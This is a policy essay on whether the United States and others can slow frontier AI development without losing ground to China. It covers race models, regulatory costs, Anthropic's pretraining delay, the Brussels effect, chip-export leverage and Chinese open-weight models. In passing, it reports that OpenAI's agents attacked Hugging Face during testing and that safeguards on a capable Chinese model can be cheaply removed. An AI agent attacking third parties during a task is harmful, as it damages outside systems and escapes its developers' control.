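In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The signers also warned that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up.

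Officials in Washington were mostly unreceptive. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, relays Reuters reports of two reactions. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium on AI development would end the United States' competitive edge over China, and that AI companies can regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that AI labs should be accountable for what they create, but that it was important to stay ahead of China. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) reports that President Trump said the United States was leading and that he wanted to keep it that way.

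Johnson rejected a moratorium, which Amodei had not proposed. Bessent's position is compatible with some regulation, such as making developers pay for the damage their models cause. Neither statement settles what the government should do about a rule that causes a delay of a few weeks.

Amodei also accepts much of their premise. The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) quotes the warning in his essay that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He wants tighter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on distillation, the training of a model on a better model's outputs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. He and Johnson differ largely over how much the United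 States can slow down and still keep its lead.

### The arithmetic of a lead

Suppose that the leading state's developers are 12 months ahead. Rules that cost them 4 months leave a lead of 8, while rules that cost 15 months put them 3 months behind. If the rival also regulates, its delay counts in the leader's favour:

remaining lead = initial lead − leader's delay + follower's delay

Some rules slow developers continuously instead of once. If the leader works at 80% of its old pace and the rival does not slow down, the lead shrinks by 0.2 months every month. A 12-month lead would last five years, and a 4-month lead 20 months.

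That calculation assumes that the rival's speed does not depend on the leader's. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that planners should ask how big the gap would be after an American slowdown. Some Chinese capability is homegrown, and some comes from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. If half of China's progress depended on American progress (a made-up share), a 20% American slowdown would also slow China by 10%. The 4-month lead would then last 40 months instead of 20. A follower that has caught up also has less to copy, so overtaking is probably harder than catching up.

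### Two models of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents the best-known mathematical model of this problem. Each AI team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. A rival's safe win is worth 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

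Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader's safety level is s, the follower can overtake only by lowering its own to just under s − Δ, which then becomes its chance of a good outcome. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is s(1 − e), where e is the level of enmity between the teams. The follower therefore has no reason to overtake if s is at most Δ/e, and the leader chooses exactly that level (or 1, if Δ/e is higher). With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, the leader takes only 20% of the possible precautions, and the chance of disaster is 80%. Armstrong and colleagues found that the race becomes more dangerous with more enmity, more teams or, less obviously, more knowledge of each other's capabilities.

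Under the same payoffs, a law that binds only the follower unexpectedly leads to a safer winning AI than a law that binds only the leader. If the leader must take every precaution, the follower can win with a safety level just below 1 − Δ, and it has no reason to go lower. If the law binds only the follower, the leader can take every precaution and still win. The table gives the chance that the winner's AI is safe when e = 1.

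| Leader's advantage (Δ) | No rules | Full precautions for the leader only | Full precautions for the follower only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% (leader wins) | 80% (follower wins) | 100% (leader wins) |
| 0.5 | 50% (leader wins) | 50% (follower wins) | 100% (leader wins) |
| 0.8 | 80% (leader wins) | 20% (follower wins) | 100% (leader wins) |

Johnson's fear about who wins is correct in this version of the model. But when the race is close, regulating the leader makes the world safer, because the follower can win without hurrying. When the leader is far ahead, the same law is harmful, because a hostile follower has to abandon most precautions to overtake it. A less hostile follower might not try. At e = 0.5, the follower gives up whenever the lead is above 0.5, and the regulated leader wins safely.

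A weak law can be the worst option. If the lead is 0.2 and the law requires only 0.3 of the possible precautions, the follower wins while taking only 0.1 of them, half the level in a race without rules. These results depend heavily on both teams wanting as much safety as the race allows. A developer that thinks the danger is imaginary would take no precautions in any of these cases.

In *To Regulate or Not*, Han and colleagues (2020) model a race in which developers choose each round whether to act safely. A safe developer spends resources on safety and moves one step, while an unsafe one skips that expense and moves further. The first to complete a set number of steps wins a large prize, and developers who finish together share it. Unsafe developers risk a disaster that wipes out their gains. Over time, developers copy whichever strategy earns more.

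If the race is 12 steps long, safe developers moving 1 step per round finish in 12 rounds, while unsafe ones moving 1.5 steps finish in 8. A developer required to be safe would lose to an unsafe rival from an even start, and would need a head start of more than 4 steps to win.

Han and colleagues conclude that only some races need regulation. Suppose the final prize is much larger than everything earned on the way. Two unsafe developers collect it 1.5 times as fast as two safe ones, but each keeps its share only with probability 1 − p, where p is the risk of disaster. The unsafe pair does better if 1.5 × (1 − p) is more than 1, which means a risk below one third. Above about 78%, safe behaviour spreads without regulation. Between those values, everyone would be better off safe, but unsafe behaviour spreads because a safe developer wins nothing against an unsafe one.

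The lower limit of one third is far too high for real policy, because in this model a disaster harms only the careless developer, which loses its winnings. A government that cared about bystanders would want rules to apply at a much lower risk.

### How durable the American lead is

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, tries to refute the case for racing on its own terms. Abiri argues that anyone who wants to drop safety rules for national security must believe that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that safety rules cause serious delay, and that getting there first brings more security than the haste destroys.

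Abiri cites Stanford's figures as evidence against a durable lead in AI. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed models, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. Both gaps narrowed even though the United States had far more AI compute and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion.

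Abiri attributes the convergence to falling costs, open publication and the movement of researchers between companies and countries. The price of running a model of a given quality fell about 280-fold in two years. In 2023, developers openly released about two-thirds of new foundation models (large models that others can build on). Export controls also pushed Chinese developers to get more out of weaker chips.

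More recent figures suggest the lead is still only months. Earlier estimates put leading Chinese systems three to eight months behind in mid-2026. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a figure from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. In late November, Ahmed (2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, pointing to export controls and the crackdown on distillation.

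Percentages are harder to use. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that the performance gap was about 3% in October, the lowest on record. Stanford's figure of 1.7% from early 2025 was lower, so the two presumably measure different things. Neither figure shows how many months a Chinese developer would need to close the gap.

Abiri is right that speed has not given the United States a lead of several years. But a gap of four to nine months that persists while both sides advance is durable in the sense that the leader keeps getting each new capability first. The past may also be a poor guide if AI takes over most AI research. A developer that reached that point a few months early could pull far ahead before its rival did.

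A short lead also weakens the case for strict unilateral rules. The 12-month lead in the arithmetic above is longer than any of these estimates. If the lead were four months, rules that delayed the leading state by four months would eliminate it.

### How much speed rules cost

Abiri calls the second belief the "low drag" assumption, a confusing name for the claim that rules slow developers down a lot. The evidence against it comes mostly from other industries. British fintech firms that tested products in a "sandbox" supervised by a regulator got permission to sell them 40% faster than usual. Those that completed the tests attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, though much of that difference may exist because investors would have preferred these firms anyway.

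Medicine is a better comparison, because regulators there can refuse to approve a product. The US Food and Drug Administration's median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress changed the process in 1992 and later years. Abiri reasonably concludes that deadlines and well-funded reviewers make strict regulation faster. But 9.9 months is longer than the American lead over China in AI, so even a review that drug companies would consider quick could put American developers behind.

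China provides the most direct evidence. Regulators held back Baidu's ERNIE-Bot for about six months during a security assessment. Most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks, once companies knew what documents to submit. The first developer through a new process may therefore face a delay that later ones avoid.

Abiri concedes that bad rules can be costly. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, and 90% of small banks reported higher compliance costs. But these costs are financial, and a frontier developer may be able to pay lawyers and auditors without slowing its researchers.

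None of these figures measures how much complying with California's SB 53 or the EU's AI Act slows a frontier developer, and direct measurements are hard to find. SB 53 probably slows developers only a little, since it lets them write their own standards and does not make them wait for approval. A requirement to prove that a model is safe before training the next one could slow them far more.

Carelessness also causes delays. Parrack points out in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months. If tighter rules prevented even some of these setbacks, the net delay would be smaller than the delay the rules impose, and it might be zero.

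### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making future models more capable. Amodei suggested that the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

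Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate that the six-week delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, although they think the true figure is slightly higher (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so its staff can start the postponed run with improved methods.

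The estimates for the waiting periods are larger. The forecasters assume that developers observe the wait throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research. For the 60–90-day version, they also assume that it starts in January 2027 and that developers wait after every incremental improvement.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
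|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

A 14-day wait delays progress more than a single six-week postponement because it applies to each new model. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, still considers the 14-day wait hopelessly short. Häggström imagines six more generations of models before AI reaches the most dangerous levels, so even if every wait delayed progress by its full length, the total delay would be only 84 days.

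A pause by one company is weak evidence of how a rule for every developer in a state would work. If Anthropic waits, OpenAI and Google can continue, so the frontier may hardly slow down. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Leicht argues that if a single major developer refuses to join, almost as much risk remains as before. A national rule would remove that problem at home and protect a careful company from losing customers to a less careful American competitor, so companies could accept longer delays than any would choose alone.

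Strict national rules could reduce the United States' lead over China by much more than the "2 to 3 days" in the Anthropic case. A law could limit the experiments and smaller training runs that Anthropic is continuing, and a rule that slowed development would use up part of the lead. The modelled loss from a 60–90-day wait is up to five months, which is more than the whole of a four-month lead and more than half of a nine-month one.

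### Whether staying ahead makes a country safer

Finally, Abiri disputes the belief that reaching the frontier first brings a net security benefit. This belief has a respected precedent in the work of the political scientist A.F.K. Organski, who argued that a large imbalance of power keeps the peace because the stronger side need not fight and the weaker side would be foolish to. Abiri replies that racing without safeguards makes cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term, later puts biological weapons within reach of more groups, and could end with systems that nobody controls, all of which can harm even the country leading the race.

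OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while the United States was ahead, so leading in AI does not prevent accidents. It may still help with defence, because a country with better models can find and repair weaknesses in its software before an opponent attacks them. Amodei also expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. Abiri's argument is strongest for capabilities that soon leak or spread, and weaker for an advantage in compute, which is harder to copy.

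In the earlier worked example, the state behind is a fifth as dangerous as the one in front. Regulating only the leading state cuts the yearly risk of catastrophe from 11.8% to 3.0% if it stays ahead, but only to 10.2% if an unregulated rival overtakes it. If the rules caused the country to lose its lead, most of their benefit would be lost too.

Johnson and Bessent would add a harm that this calculation omits: the power China would gain from leading. Someone who considers that outcome nearly as bad as a catastrophe (a high e in the race model) could reasonably oppose rules that risk the lead, but this is no reason to oppose rules that would leave the lead secure.

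### Rules in the United States alone

A leading state can slow down somewhat and still stay ahead, and Parrack argues that the American lead is bigger than the gap between American and Chinese models suggests. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. One leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, which may make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. Research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute, because many experiments have to wait for earlier results.

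On these figures, an American lab could match its Chinese counterpart's research compute with about 29% of its own and use the rest for safety work, security and customers. For the two countries as a whole, suppose China has one unit of compute and the United States has nine. If China uses half a unit for research, the United States could match that and have 8.5 units left, 17 times China's remaining half unit.

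The weakness of this argument is that American compute belongs to rival companies. Parrack considers the objection that China could pool its compute when the United States can't. China's total compute at the end of 2025, even including smuggled chips, was only slightly more than OpenAI's. If China put most of its chips into a single project, it could roughly match any one American developer, but it would have to take those chips from other uses.

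A national rule would also end part of the race among American companies. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, danger increases with the number of competing teams. An American lab's closest rival is usually another American lab. If all American labs had to take the same precautions, none would fall behind the others by complying. American rules could therefore make frontier development noticeably safer even if China ignored them.

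How much the American lead can improve safety depends on how long the safety work takes. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown, far more than the lead allows, so the United States would need a deal with China. Lifland's preferred plan begins with an American pause to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. If negotiations failed, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei seems to think a domestic slowdown could achieve much more by itself.

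### Rules in China alone

A country that is already behind may fall further behind if it regulates alone. If China starts six months behind the United States and its rules delay it by four months, the gap grows to ten months. That would hurt Chinese companies, but American opponents of regulation fear the opposite, that the gap will shrink.

China offers a partial test, because its rules for public chatbots have been stricter than American ones since 2023. Abiri cites analysts in China who warned that these rules might slow Chinese companies more than Western ones. Yet the gap between Chinese and American models on Chatbot Arena shrank sharply while the rules were in force, though it might have shrunk even faster without them. Chinese developers may have been able to catch up because the rules mostly don't cover research and training.

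Strict Chinese rules on training would be a more serious test. In the race model they would make the world much safer, because the leader could take every precaution and still win. In practice American developers might accept the bigger lead without taking more precautions, or keep racing each other. A careful follower still helps the leader by weakening the argument that the leader would lose too much by slowing down.

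### Chinese responses to the slowdown debate

Beijing's first response to Amodei's essay was hostile. The foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the American discussion "fear-mongering" that would hamper global AI governance, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026), on the news site ChinaTechNews. Global Times called the essay a "Cold War script". The Chinese experts quoted by Qi saw little difference between the Americans who wanted to slow AI down and those who did not, because in their view both groups wanted to contain China.

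In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2026), Sheehan and Zhuang found that the official attacks were overwhelmingly about how Amodei described China and only lightly touched on slowing down. This is unsurprising because his essay proposed a slowdown together with tighter export controls on China. Chinese officials could see this as a plan to hold Chinese companies back and then write the world's rules without them.

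Sheehan and Zhuang found scepticism more often than rejection outside government. Some Chinese commentators doubted Amodei's motives, and others doubted that a slowdown was feasible. In private conversations, some influential members of China's AI policy community expressed growing concern about frontier risks and interest in slowing down as one response. That is far from support, but it makes China's refusal to slow down less certain than many Americans assume.

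Chinese official language shifted somewhat in November. *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). The article did not call for a slowdown, and some readers took it as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy. Chinese companies are still pushing ahead. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", the kind of work Amodei's waiting period would restrict.

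In the interview with Leicht and Singer, Singer thinks that Beijing's rejection probably reflects its rivalry with Washington more than a permanent position, and that Beijing may reconsider as Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. In that case, an American slowdown would have to last only until that evidence appeared, but nobody knows whether it will appear within four months, or within nine.

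## Whether one state's rules reach developers and users abroad

Laws often have effects beyond a state's borders, but the race models treat each state's rules as binding only its own developers. Companies may follow a strict country's rules everywhere because selling two versions of a product costs too much, or they may move to a country with laxer rules. A government that controls something other countries need, such as advanced chips, can demand that they regulate AI in return for access.

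Rules that spread weaken the case for separate national scores, and developers that can easily leave make a high score misleading.

### The Brussels effect

*The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) describes how strict EU rules spread through markets. The EU regulates what companies sell in Europe, and many companies then follow the same rules elsewhere, without any treaty or threat, because making one product for the whole world is cheaper than making two. *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014), a shorter version of the argument, gives the example of soft plastic toys, which no longer come with McDonald's meals in the United States.

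Bradford gives five conditions for the effect. The jurisdiction needs a large market, the expertise to write and enforce rules, and a willingness to make them strict. The rules must apply to something that can't easily leave, such as consumers, rather than something mobile, such as capital. A company's product or conduct must also be hard to divide between markets, for legal, technical or economic reasons.

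Bradford calls the effect "de facto" when companies change their behaviour abroad without any new law there. It becomes "de jure" when other governments adopt the rules, often because exporters who already meet a strict standard lobby their own governments to impose it on domestic rivals.

### When a developer sells one model everywhere

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied this theory to the first draft of the EU's AI Act. In their account, a company must decide whether to stay in Europe and, if it stays, whether to sell the European version everywhere.

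Market size matters most for a developer's first decision, whether to stay in the EU market. Siegmann and Anderljung put European spending on AI at $17 billion in 2021, or 20% of the $85 billion spent worldwide. Estimates of Europe's share were 15% based on GDP and 22% based on software sales. A developer with €20 billion in revenue might therefore earn €3 billion to €4 billion in the EU, and it would leave only if complying cost more than the profit on those sales.

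The second decision depends on what a separate version would cost. Leaving aside other countries' own rules, the company sells one version everywhere if

sales lost abroad + extra running costs abroad < cost of a second version

Suppose a developer that sold its European version everywhere would lose €100 million of sales outside Europe and spend €20 million more on running costs there. It would still sell that version everywhere if making a second one required another training run costing €500 million. But if the developer only had to switch off a filter, at a cost of €5 million, it would sell a model without the filter outside Europe.

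Siegmann and Anderljung call an expensive split "early forking", because the two versions have to diverge early in development. They thought a worldwide effect was likely for some general-purpose models, particularly if compliance required changes to pretraining. Their test gives mixed results when applied to European duties.

| Duty | Can a developer comply only in Europe? | Likely effect elsewhere |
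|---|---|---|
| Labelling AI-generated content | Yes, with labels for European users | Weak |
| Reducing a risk with an output filter | Yes, with a filter for European users | Weak |
| Respecting copyright in training data | Only by training a second model | Strong, unless the developer keeps the model out of Europe |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | No, because every copy has the same abilities | Strong |
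| Protecting model weights from theft | No, because every copy has the same weights | Strong |

The strong effects are mostly on duties that matter for catastrophic risk, so European law could make American models safer. But a test result doesn't protect anyone by itself. If European officials order a developer to fix a danger revealed by a test, the developer may be able to apply the fix to European users only.

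Privacy law offers some evidence that companies voluntarily extend European rules to users outside Europe. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a finding that 58% of popular websites gave American users two rights from the EU's data protection law, to have their data erased and to take it elsewhere. The other 42% did not offer both, although software that can delete Europeans' data could presumably be used for Americans too.

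### Who signed the EU code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has been a test of the theory since July 2025. Companies that follow the code to show that they comply with the AI Act get less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Companies that refuse to sign must still obey the Act, as Kroet (2025) reported when the first 26 companies signed.

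By September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security. Neither Meta nor any of the leading Chinese developers was on the list. Four of the five American companies that use the most compute for frontier work had therefore accepted the safety chapter.

The signatures show that most American frontier developers would rather comply than leave Europe. They don't show that any company changed a model for users elsewhere, and public evidence of such a change is hard to find. The code may have required little new work from some signatories. Scholefield and colleagues note that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI were already testing their models for some dangerous abilities, under policies that in some cases date from 2023.

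The code could still have an effect by making those tests harder to abandon. A company can drop a voluntary policy when a competitor gets ahead, but a signatory that dropped the tests would have to prove to the Commission in some other way that it was meeting its legal duties. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have also joined a task force on applying the code, which the Commission's AI Office leads and which first met in late January 2026 (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model developers see EU launch task force*). Regular meetings between a few large companies probably make a common worldwide practice more likely. Siegmann and Anderljung expected the effect to be stronger in industries with few competitors, partly because companies there can more easily agree on the same approach.

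A separate European code on labelling AI-generated content had about 190 signatories by the end of July 2026, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* (2026). That number is weak evidence of worldwide influence, because companies can easily add labels only in Europe.

### Products withheld from Europe and the American response

Some companies have kept products out of Europe instead of changing them. In July 2024, Meta told the news site Axios that it would not release its next multimodal model (one that handles images as well as text) in the EU because regulation there was too unpredictable. The dispute was mainly about privacy law and the data Meta could use for training, not the AI Act. The case fits the theory well, since a rule about training data forces a company to either train a second model or forgo a European release.

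The American government has also pushed back. At a Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said the United States would not accept foreign governments tightening rules on American technology companies. That August, President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and regulations he considered discriminatory, though he did not name the AI Act.

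Bradford argued in 2014 that foreign governments could do little to restrain European regulators. That argument looks weaker for AI, because Europe depends on American models and chips far more than it ever depended on American toys. The EU has postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems, but this may not reflect American pressure, since European companies had also lobbied for the delay and it did not cover frontier models.

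The Brussels effect is weakest over what companies do before they sell anything. European power over sales would have done little to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, for example, because OpenAI was still testing the agents that carried it out. OpenAI's signature on the code should therefore only modestly raise an estimate of how tightly rules constrain American developers.

### Governments that copy foreign rules

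Strict rules can also spread when other legislatures adopt them. Siegmann and Anderljung describe four reasons this may happen with EU law. A government may think the EU's law is good, the EU may promote it in international bodies, companies that already comply may lobby for it, or the EU may make trade depend on adopting it. By 2022, six countries, including Japan, Argentina and New Zealand, had adopted rules similar to the EU's data protection law.

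Siegmann and Anderljung thought China was more likely than the American federal government to borrow from the AI Act. China had already used European laws on chemicals, hazardous substances and personal data as models. But it was writing its own AI rules early, and it was unlikely to copy limits on the state's use of AI. They doubted that Chinese companies would follow European rules voluntarily, because most of the dominant ones did little business abroad and the rest tended to sell separate products there. No Chinese companies appear on the code's list, which is consistent with their doubts.

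In the United States, they expected states to copy first, which could then prompt companies to ask for a federal law. States have copied to the extent that New York and Illinois followed much of California's law, although California did not directly copy any European statute. The federal government has so far moved in the opposite direction.

Few other countries could start such a process alone. Britain hosts Google DeepMind, but *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) concludes that the country lacks both America's direct influence over the industry and the EU's power to shape markets. A strict British law would bind work done in London, but Google could avoid it by moving some of that work to California.

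### What factories did when environmental rules tightened

Economists have long studied how companies relocate in response to environmental rules. The "pollution haven" hypothesis predicts that strict rules raise costs and gradually push polluting industries into countries with laxer rules. The opposing Porter hypothesis predicts that strict rules encourage companies to find better methods, and that the savings can outweigh the cost of complying.

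*The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness* (Dechezleprêtre and Sato, 2017) reviewed studies of what happened after governments introduced environmental rules. It found harmful short-run effects on trade, jobs, productivity and plant location, especially in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy, but these effects were small compared with general trends in production.

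One likely reason is that complying was cheap. In 2005, American pulp, steel and oil refining plants spent about 1% of their turnover on environmental rules, and the average manufacturer spent 0.4%, according to figures that Dechezleprêtre and Sato cite. Few companies would abandon a steelworks to save 1% of turnover. The evidence has gaps, since spending surveys leave out companies that closed because of the rules, and nobody has a good way to compare how strict different countries' rules are. Still, Bradford also concluded that companies had not moved to pollution havens in the large numbers that people feared.

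Rules for AI could cost proportionally more. Siegmann and Anderljung report that the European Commission estimated the first draft of the AI Act would add 6–10% to the cost of developing a high-risk system, and that a study it had commissioned put the figure as high as 17%. Both estimates predate the law and concern products such as hiring software, and the Commission called its own range a theoretical maximum. Delay may matter more to a frontier developer than the added cost.

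### How easily AI developers can move

Part of a frontier developer's work is much easier to move than a steelworks. A company with access to data centres in two countries can do its next training run in either without moving any equipment. Computing already moves in response to law. Chinese developers, for example, rent foreign data centres to use chips that American export controls keep out of China.

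Building a new data centre abroad is harder than moving computing workloads there, because it requires land, permits and enormous amounts of electricity. Companies often do it anyway, for reasons such as cheap power and foreign investment. Research staff can relocate more easily than data centres, but their employer can't make them move. A company that moved its headquarters from San Francisco to a country with laxer rules might lose many of its best researchers to competitors in the city.

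Developers would also gain little by moving a training run elsewhere, because most current American and European rules apply to companies that serve local users, wherever they train their models. A rule that applied only to training inside a state's borders would be much easier to avoid, which is a good reason not to write one that way.

So far, AI developers have threatened to leave over regulation more often than they have left. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act. Within days he said it had no plans to leave, and OpenAI later signed the code of practice. Clear cases of a frontier developer moving its research staff abroad to avoid safety rules are hard to find. This is only weakly reassuring, because no government has yet imposed a rule as burdensome as a long wait before training. The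 environmental studies cover rules that companies could tolerate, so they can't show what a developer would do if compliance meant losing to its competitors.

### Chips in exchange for regulation

A state worried that developers will move abroad to avoid its rules could try to leave them no loosely regulated place to move to. Trager and colleagues proposed in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) that an international body certify jurisdictions instead of companies. Participating states would refuse to import goods made with AI from an uncertified jurisdiction and could also refuse to sell that jurisdiction specialised chips. Aviation works somewhat similarly. An international organisation audits how each state oversees its airlines, and other states can restrict flights from countries with poor oversight.

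*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) develops the part of this idea that concerns chips, by analogy with nuclear technology. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty may not export nuclear material to states that do not meet International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards. Under Belfield's proposed "Secure Chips Agreement", members would likewise refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state without adequate regulation of frontier AI. An international AI agency would set the standard and check which states met it.

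Limits on chip exports are partly meant to prevent "compute havens", countries that would attract AI developers with lax rules, as tax havens attract money. A state that regulates its own AI companies has an obvious reason not to allow chip sales to a country that plans to undercut its rules.

Several facts about the chip industry make the plan more realistic than it may sound. Many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, all in the United States and allied countries. By comparison, each item that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Stockpiling doesn't help a country for long, because new chips soon make old ones uncompetitive. The scheme would also leave ordinary trade alone, because the most advanced AI chips are less than 1% of high-end chips and a tiny fraction of all chips.

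Members would have to know where the chips are. Belfield suggests starting with a registry to which as few as six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) report every transfer. Inspectors would later audit data centres at random, and manufacturers would build in features that reveal a chip's location. Members would cut off non-compliant countries only after these steps.

### Limits of chip leverage

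Belfield wrote in 2024 that chip smuggling was relatively small. Epoch AI's later estimate suggests that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025. A registry might reduce smuggling, but an agreement that failed to stop it on that scale would be a weak punishment.

An inspector certifying a country can confirm that it has a regulator, a testing laboratory and fines, but would find it much harder to confirm that its tests are good enough. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that current evaluations cannot certify a system as safe, and a certificate for a whole country would rest partly on such evaluations. Members would also have to agree on which models to cover. Trager and colleagues suggested a threshold of 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a hundredth of the threshold in American state laws, and other proposals range from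 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup>.

Chip leverage works poorly on the two leading states, which is its most serious limitation. The United States is at the centre of the supply chain. Its allies could in theory withhold Dutch chipmaking machines or Taiwanese manufacturing until Congress passed a law on frontier AI, but they depend on American protection and are very unlikely to try. China already faces a ban on the best chips whatever rules it adopts. An agreement could offer to relax that ban in return for verified regulation, which would give Beijing an incentive it now lacks. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies without China is more likely.

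Conditional supply would work best on countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which import many advanced chips and, when Belfield wrote, had no effective regime for frontier AI. It could prevent new weak links but would do little about the existing leaders. Progress would also be slow, judging by the nuclear agency, whose model agreement on inspections came more than a decade after its founding in 1957. Leverage over chips can also be used to discourage regulation, as when Trump threatened to restrict exports to countries that regulate American companies.

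### Chinese models in American companies

Even if a state regulates its own developers strictly, its companies can still run models built abroad under different rules. This is easiest with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without contacting the developer.

In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into this practice. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They concluded that American companies increasingly adopt Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and competitive with leading American systems. Three companies are too few to show how common the practice is, and the chairmen are open critics of Beijing, but the companies' own documents and briefings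 support the basic finding.

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on computers in the United States. One model powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one.

That lack of any commercial link is a problem for regulators because the Brussels effect depends on foreign companies following rules to keep their customers, and a developer that gives its model away has no sales to lose. California could in principle apply SB 53 to a large Chinese developer whose model is accessible to Californians, but it would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no office or assets in the state, and China's content rules may not fill that gap.

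Running Qwen to answer questions about a holiday booking poses no obvious catastrophic risk. The committees' more worrying example is a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. In September 2026, an American developer reported that this model could build complete cyberattack tools by itself about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview's developer had considered it too dangerous for general release. Anyone can download Zhipu's model and remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Withholding Mythos Preview therefore delayed public access to this one ability by about five months.

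### Proposed remedies and their costs

The chairmen compare Chinese models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese telecoms manufacturers. A House committee warned about the equipment in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. A model is easier to replace than thousands of radio masts, although the committees estimate that replacing a model can take months of work. Models are much harder to find than masts, because a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product that other companies buy.

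Several of the 12 recommendations are meant to make these models visible. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists an "AI bill of materials", which would record the models in a product as a food label records ingredients, a standard for tracing where models come from, and systematic evaluation of Chinese models. These measures are fairly cheap, but they depend on every supplier in the chain knowing and disclosing what it used.

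The committees would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. A ban raises costs for companies that must switch models, and it is an imprecise safety measure because it selects models by origin. It would exclude a well-tested Chinese model and allow a poorly tested American one. Requiring every model used in a power station to pass the same tests would address the danger more directly, though someone would have to design and pay for the tests.

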